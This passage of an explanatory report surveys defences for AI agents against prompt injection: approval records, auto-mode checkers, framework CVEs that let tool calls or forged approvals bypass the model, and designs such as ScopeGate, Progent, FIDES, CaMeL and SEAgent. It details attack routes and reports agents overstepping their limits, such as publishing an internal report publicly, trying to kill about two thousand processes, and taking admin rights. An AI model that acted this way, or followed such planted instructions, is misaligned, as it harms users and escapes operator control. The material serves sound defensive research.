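An effect missing from an approval request matters when knowing about it would change the decision. Leaving out that an installation writes files may not matter, since most developers expect it. But suppose two projects use the same command, `npm run build`, and one build script only writes a file while the other also contacts a server. A policy that forbids network access should allow the first and block the second. If the approver receives identical information about both, no rule based on that information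 can guarantee the right decision on both. An approver who says yes with probability *p* is right about the first build with probability *p* and about the second with probability 1 − *p*, and these can't both be 1.

Across 111 pairs of approval records and observed runs, 40 records omitted at least one effect of the run. General knowledge of what each command does filled the gaps in 23 of those records, and the project's files filled the gaps in four more. In 10 of 11 runs of real public projects, the record omitted at least one effect, and the project files revealed all the missing effects.

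The researchers built the other 100 cases as test fixtures, so 40 out of 111 doesn't estimate how often gaps occur in ordinary work. Only 8 of the 40 records with gaps had direct evidence that someone or something had approved the command, and none met the researchers' full standard for linking an approval to everything that followed. The study shows that approval records can be incomplete, but it doesn't document an attack on a real user.

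One remedy is to predict a command's effects from the project's files and include them in the approval record. In a test on 17 workflows that ran, this reduced the effects missing from the record from 10 to 3. However, the policy that used these predictions triggered another approval request in 17 of 18 cases, even though 9 of the workflows had no additional class of effect. A more selective rule triggered a request in 7 of 18 cases but missed two of the seven workflows whose basic record was incomplete. More frequent requests would also add to the fatigue Anthropic measured.

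Predictions can also be wrong. In the `npm run build` example, a checker that read the build script was right to block the version that used the network. When Zhang and colleagues tried five rewritten versions of that script, the checker wrongly allowed two.

### What judgment still does well

Judgment can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped during the company's own use of Claude Code. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

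Well-trained models also resist many attacks without help. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code over 288 attacked episodes. The agent proposed no unauthorised action and completed the task every time. The episodes used only 24 different tasks and attacks written beforehand, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

A separate checker helps more when the agent itself is less resistant to attack. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so auto mode had little left to stop. With it, no attack succeeded against three Claude models. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without a checker and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude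 model, so the test doesn't measure how any of these systems would respond to attacks designed for them.

### Tools that ran without the model

Refusal training can prevent a tool call only if the model decides whether to make it. In 2026 Amazon fixed a flaw in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, that let users bypass that decision. A user could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the harness could run it as if the model had proposed it.

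According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), this bypassed both the model and its security controls. The user had to be logged in and could reach only the tools the developer had connected to that agent. For the marketplace, those tools could still have included `issue_refund`. A refund limit in the payment service would still have applied, since it doesn't depend on the model.

AWS credits Aviyam Ivgi and Hedi Ingber with reporting the flaw. Straiker, a security company, lists a 5 August conference talk by the two, the day after the advisory, about using managed agent platforms to steal credentials. By 31 July, AWS had fixed the flaw by rejecting any request whose final message contains a tool call supplied by the user. Customers did not need to do anything.

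NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, that let attackers bypass human approval. An attacker who could change or add to a session's history could forge the response that confirms a tool call, and the framework would then run the tool although nobody had approved it. The framework did not check whether the tool belonged to that agent, whether the tool required confirmation, or whether the confirmed arguments matched those in the original call.

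Google rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, links to Google's fix in the kit's public code. Developers have to install the fixed version themselves because the kit runs inside their own software.

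## Checking calls outside the model

Text that misleads an agent can also mislead a model that reviews the agent's work. One way to avoid this is to treat everything the agent's model produces as a proposal and have ordinary code check each proposed call against rules that the model cannot write or change. The call runs only if it passes. The check ignores the model's reasoning, so a call that breaks the rules is blocked even if the model was misled by a false policy notice or reasoned its way into an attack.

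Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain the idea through the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that everything else relies on for security. In a conventional computer, these parts behave the same way every time, but a language model does not. If a model refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model allows it. The researchers doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on such a component.

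*Delegation Without Trust* turns this into a test for any design. The agent must be unable to exceed the authority someone gave it, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. A company whose system passes does not need to know what caused a bad call. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a planted instruction and a model tampered with before deployment can produce the same tool call, and the same rule blocks both. The rule would also catch an honest mistake, such as a wrong account number.

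### One payout change through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate to add the per-call check that the framework audit found missing. It runs between the model and the tools, and its algorithm is short:

```
decide(call, context, policy):
    if call.tool is not in policy:              deny   # scope
    rule = policy[call.tool]
    for each argument k that rule restricts:
        if call.args[k] is not in rule.allowed[k]:

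deny   # argument values
    if rule covers money:
        a = call.args[rule.amount_field]
        if not (a is finite and 0 <= a <= rule.ceiling):

deny   # money ceiling
    if rule requires a key and context has none:

deny   # idempotency
    allow
    if any step causes an error:                deny   # default deny
```

Suppose an email leads the marketplace's support agent to propose `update_payout_account` with a stranger's bank account number.

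1. **Scope.** The policy includes this tool, so the check continues. A misspelled tool name, or a tool the agent had discovered for itself, would fail here.
2. **Argument values.** The stranger's account is not on the list of verified accounts. ScopeGate refuses the call, and the payment service never receives it.
3. **Money ceiling.** The payout call would not have reached this stage, which matters more for refunds. With a £50 ceiling, a £4,000 refund would fail.
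4. **Idempotency.** A call that changes something may need an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. Trusted software supplies the key, which limits the damage from an agent stuck in a loop.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

The payout is safe only if the list of accounts is safe, so Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly or before the session starts.

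The example policy in Mellafe Zuvic's test covers one merchant with one verified account. If a marketplace with 2,000 sellers listed all their accounts in one policy, an email could redirect one seller's earnings to another seller's verified account, because the algorithm checks each argument separately. The marketplace would have to load a separate policy for the seller concerned, and give sellers who change banks another way to verify a new account, such as a form behind their login.

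Mellafe Zuvic first tested ScopeGate on 48 disguised or malformed calls, using tricks such as invisible characters, look-alike letters and altered tool names. None got through. An attacking model, GLM-5.2, then made 40 attempts, receiving the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless.

In a simulated payment service, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air both attempted an unauthorised payout in ten out of ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every one. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls from the two models. Ten legitimate calls are too few to show that wrongful refusals are rare, because a checker that refused one legitimate call in ten would still allow all ten about a third of the time.

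The 48 calls exposed a fault in an earlier prototype. Computers use the value NaN ("not a number") for undefined results such as zero divided by zero, and NaN is neither greater nor less than any number. The prototype refused only amounts greater than the ceiling, so it let NaN through. The current version rejects NaN because it requires a finite number between zero and the ceiling. Ordinary code can contain mistakes too, but an attacker can't undo this fix by rewording an email.

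### Rules that change with the task

A fixed policy suits an agent that does the same few jobs, but it suits a personal assistant less well because nobody knows in advance whom the user will want to email. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

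In one example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, so the policy model proposes allowing three more tools. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, but no rule allows the agent to send email.

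The policy model reads the planted text too, so it might propose a rule that allows the theft. To prevent this, Progent compares the old and new policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether the agent's new permissions, *P*′, would allow anything that the old ones, *P*, did not. If they would, the change needs approval, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

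With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another test of prompt injection, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. With Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant agent, the rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

These figures barely test the guarantee, because Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the quality of the model-written rules. The first policy alone, written before the agent had read anything hostile, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which should reduce the fatigue that Anthropic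 measured in its testers.

### Labels that travel with the data

A rule about argument values doesn't record where a value came from. FIDES does, by attaching labels to everything the agent handles. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed it at Microsoft. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both:

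{Ann, Ben, Cat} ∩ {Ben, Cat, Dan} = {Ben, Cat}.

Anything that includes untrusted data becomes untrusted.

FIDES can then enforce two policies before each call. Under the integrity policy, an agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the call. Under the confidentiality policy, it may send data only to people allowed to read that data. The confidentiality policy would stop the support agent from putting one customer's address in a reply to another, even though the agent may email both.

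Under the integrity policy, an ordinary agent that has read a stranger's email can take no consequential action for the rest of the task, because its whole context is now untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with the name of a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the task requires reading the contents, the planning model can call a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools.

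For example, a user might ask the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email proposes a meeting. The quarantined model returns only yes or no to the planner, then puts the details in a variable that goes directly to the calendar. An attacker can still invent a meeting or falsify its time, but cannot make the planner send an email instead.

Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without an attack, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

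| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent, but none succeeded against either agent once checks were added. AgentDojo's scoring showed a few successes with checks, but Costa and colleagues found that these were blocked calls or actions the policy permitted. The policies provide the security but reduce the number of tasks the agents complete, and the variables recover some of that loss. Averaged over the four groups, the agents completed 84% of tasks without checks, 42% with checks alone and 50% with FIDES.

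A better planner, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68% and its average lead over an ordinary agent with checks from 8% to 16%. Both models are now old, so a current one might lose much less.

The absence of successful attacks is partly due to how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company that labels its own data has no list of the fields attackers will use, and one field wrongly marked as trusted could let an attack through. Also, FIDES tracks the data in a call but not what an outsider could infer from the sequence of calls. If the agent contacts a lawyer only when a confidential file mentions a lawsuit, an outsider who sees the call can infer that the file mentions one.

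### A plan made before the agent reads anything

FIDES and CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) both use the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the pattern as a way to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context. CaMeL makes its plan before acting, while FIDES plans as it goes.

In CaMeL, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a Python program. A quarantined model without tools processes emails, web pages and files. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that a special interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of each value and applies security policies before each tool call. If a user asks for a summary of some invoices, the program contains steps to read and summarise them. An instruction planted in an invoice can spoil the summary, but it cannot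 add a payment because the program has already been written.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and keeps task performance comparable. An independent test found a higher cost. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, ran several defences on the same version of GPT-4o in November 2025:

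| Defence | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, ASB | AgentDojo tasks completed | Time per task, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 31.0% | 80.4% | 1.0 |
| Progent, policies written by hand | 0% | 0% | 72.2% | 0.8 |
| Progent, policies written by a model | 2.7% | 6.3% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| CaMeL, without hand-written policies | 1.2% | 7.2% | 59.8% | 3.5 |

The attack rates are averages over several styles of attack, so the unprotected rate on AgentDojo is far below Progent's 39.9%. CaMeL did worst on travel tasks, completing 25% of them compared with 70% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues attribute its losses to the fixed program, which cannot adapt when a tool returns an unexpected result.

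The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL. The researchers switched off the parts that need manual configuration, so they tested the separation of the two models but not the policies on data. The full system should stop more attacks, though it might complete fewer tasks. The comparison also favors Progent's hand-written policies, because their writers knew a lot about the tests.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that work together. In one scenario, planted text in a database reaches both a database agent and the orchestrator through tool results. CaMeL treats the text as untrusted and keeps it from changing what either agent does. The problem is harder when one agent's message serves as another agent's request, because CaMeL treats the request it plans from as trusted. The second agent would need information about whether untrusted text had shaped the message.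 *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as models become better at planning and writing code.

### A graph of what influenced what

SEAgent, a January 2026 system from Ji and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that comparison, also tracks information but does so without changing the agent's design. It keeps a graph with points for users, agents, tools and databases, and an arrow for every transfer of information. Its rules are a form of mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what is allowed and individual programs cannot change that policy.

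Each tool has five labels, covering what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether they are private. A rule then forbids certain paths. The main rule against prompt injection blocks

tool *A* → … → tool *B*

if *A* returns unfiltered content from outside, and *B* writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. The dots can stand for any number of steps, so the rule applies even if the influence passes through several agents. In a case study, a search agent with hidden malicious instructions asked a smart lock agent to open the front door. A similar rule about untrusted agents blocked the call, although the lock agent itself was trustworthy.

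SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.1% to 0%. Ji and colleagues measured its usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where it made 74.7% of tool calls correctly in tasks with one tool (compared with 70.3% for an unprotected agent), 71.3% in tasks with two (compared with 79.3%) and 67.9% in tasks with three or more (compared with 63.4%). SEAgent blocked two harmless tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia first. Checking the rules took only a few milliseconds.

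SEAgent's results were more mixed when the researchers switched on the module that carries information from one request to the next. It made 50.0% of calls correctly on two-tool tasks, compared with 74.4% for an unprotected agent, but did better than the unprotected agent on the other tasks. The researchers didn't enforce the policies in their multi-agent benchmark, so its results don't show how many legitimate tasks the policies would block.

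In the marketplace, SEAgent's main rule would block every refund that followed from a buyer's email, because the email is unfiltered outside content and a refund is a sensitive action. An exception for refunds would let the agent do its job, but it would also let attackers trigger refunds by email again. Unlike ScopeGate and Progent, SEAgent allows anything that no rule forbids, including any path the rule writers forgot.

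### Proof of who delegated what

All of these checks depend on knowing whose authority a call uses. With several agents, that information can get lost, as when an orchestrator passes a payment request to a finance sub-agent without the user's read-only limit. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording who delegated authority to whom, from the user through the company and its agents to the tool, and where the content behind a call came from. Delegated credentials can provide the first record, and labels such as those in FIDES provide the second.

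*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, sets out eight requirements for such credentials:

- Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant.
- Each delegation can narrow that authority but never widen it.
- A credential works only for the agent that received it.
- Credentials expire quickly.
- Keys change automatically.
- The company can revoke authority, and the revocation takes effect promptly.
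- A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its chain of delegation.
- Software outside the model makes the decision.

Three popular frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) met none of these by default. The researchers ran a scripted agent on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The July 2026 authorisation specification for MCP did better because it ties each token to one server and gives it a short lifetime. But it has no way to narrow a token's permissions when one agent delegates to another, or to record the delegation.

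Deployed servers also fall short of the specification. The same paper cites a study by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which over 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers they tested had at least one flaw.

The individual techniques already exist, including a standard for exchanging one token for a narrower one. No existing standard combines them for agents that delegate to other agents. The researchers built a broker that does, and in the invoice case it would work as follows:

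1. The user's grant gives the orchestrator a token for reading invoices in one inbox.
2. The orchestrator asks the broker for a token for the finance sub-agent. The broker issues one that covers no more than the first, expires soon and is bound to that sub-agent's identity.
3. Planted text leads the sub-agent to attempt a payment.
4. The broker checks the token before the payment tool runs, finds only permission to read, and refuses.

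Delegation can't add permissions, so if *C*₁ is the set of actions the user granted and *C*ₙ the set after *n* − 1 delegations, then *C*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₂ ⊆ *C*₁. An agent asked to summarise invoices therefore can't pay one, even when the user is a finance director who may pay any invoice, because the agent's token carries only the permissions for this task. Someone still has to translate "summarise these invoices" into permission to read them.

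In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary shared credential could take all 8,100 actions in a simulated company, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its design. It took about 2.6 microseconds to make each decision.

One further attack worked, as the researchers expected. An attacker who can impersonate the sub-agent can use its stolen token. The tests used no live model, and the researchers have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

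### Harm inside the permitted range

A rule that allows refunds up to £50 also allows a £50 refund on a £40 order. If an assistant may buy any suitable laptop, an attacker can persuade it to choose the attacker's overpriced one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot prevent this, because the purchase needs no more access than the task requires.

In a November 2025 comparison of existing defences, Ji and colleagues traced the failures to six root causes. One was loose control over which tool the agent chose. In the ASB benchmark, the attacker's tools resemble legitimate ones, so an agent looking for market data could pick a hostile tool with a similar name and purpose. Another was restricting the tools but not their arguments. In one banking task, a user asked the agent to refund a friend, and IsolateGPT planned to read the recent transactions and then send money. A planted instruction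 changed the recipient and the amount, but the tools still ran in the planned order.

CaMeL can also run a program as planned and still act on an attacker's data. In a test by the SEAgent team, a homeowner asked an agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Text planted in the message replaced her ID with the attacker's, so the program gave the attacker access. CaMeL can apply policies based on where a value came from, but a policy that rejected IDs from messages would also have blocked the homeowner's request. The agent would need an independent record of the daughter's ID.

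Small permitted actions can also add up to harm, and ScopeGate's ceiling applies only to single calls. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a system that limits how long and how many times an agent may use a tool, and withdraws the riskier tools after a suspected attack. The system lowered attack success by about 42% on average, but it also filters text and uses model judges, so the limits account for only part of the reduction.

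### Rules with gaps and tasks without rules

Another of the six root causes was policies that failed to cover a danger. A user asked an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and Progent's policy model restricted which file the agent could read but not whom it could pay. Planted text in the bill then chose the recipient, even though Progent enforced the policy correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them. ARGUS, which ties a safeguard to an effect, depends on its authors in the same way.

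Writing a good rule for paying the bill is hard because the user wants the agent to follow the instructions in the file. FIDES blocks many of AgentDojo's banking tasks because they require the agent to read an untrusted file and do what it says. Costa and colleagues count this as correct behavior, but a user who wanted the bill paid might disagree.

The right policy can also change during a conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in a software project, which requires access to that page and its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which doesn't require permission to write. By then the agent has read the page, which may contain hostile text. Starting again with an empty context is safe, but it makes the agent forget what it has done. Keeping the context means predicting the new policy from material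 that an attacker may have influenced.

Browser agents also lack a convenient point at which to check their actions. They act through clicks and keystrokes, and limiting where an agent may click does little to limit what the click does. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, which instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, since a request to post a comment means the same thing whichever button produced it.

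### Leaks back to the planner

Separating the planner from untrusted text works only if none of that text reaches the planner. Ji and colleagues found that it could reach CaMeL's planner through error messages. The user had asked for a restaurant booking based on ratings, and the planner's program tried to convert part of a review directly into a number. The conversion failed because the text contained more than a rating, including a planted instruction. The system then sent the planner an error message that quoted the text, so that the planner could repair the program. The repaired program included the hotel booking that the attacker wanted.

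The planner never opened the review or received tool results directly, but the error message from the failed conversion included the text. A developer could prevent this by reporting the failure without quoting the text, but would then have to check every other way the text could reach the planner. A credential vault has a similar problem if a service's error message repeats the key.

The remaining two root causes are failures of the models, not of the checks around them. Model judges gave wrong verdicts, and a model trained to resist injections in documents did not resist them in tool results.

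### The designs compared

The designs can work together. For example, a broker can establish what authority an agent has, and Progent can then decide whether a particular call uses it properly. The costs below come from different tests, so only those for Progent and CaMeL are directly comparable.

| Design | What it checks | Who writes the rule | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
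| ScopeGate | The tool, argument values and amount in each call | The operator | Wrong values within the limits, and many small calls | Someone must maintain the lists of allowed values |
| Progent | The tool and argument values, under a policy for the task | A person, or a model whose expansions need approval | Bad choices among permitted values, and gaps in the policy | 72% of tasks completed with hand-written policies and 77% with model-written ones, against 80% unprotected |
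| FIDES | Whether data is trustworthy and who may read it | The operator, who also labels the data | False content in permitted messages, and hints from the sequence of calls | 50% of tasks completed, against 84% unprotected |
| CaMeL | The planned steps and the origin of each value | A model writes the plan, and the operator writes policies on data | Wrong values in planned calls, and text in error messages | 60% of tasks completed, against 80% unprotected, in 3.5 times the time |
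| SEAgent | The path of information that led to a call | The operator, who also labels the tools | Any path that no rule forbids | Few false alarms on API-Bank, but its main rule blocks sensitive actions prompted by outside content |
| Delegation broker | The scope, holder and expiry of a token | Whoever delegates, within their own authority | Misuse within the delegated task, and impersonation of an agent | Microseconds per call, plus an identity system to run |
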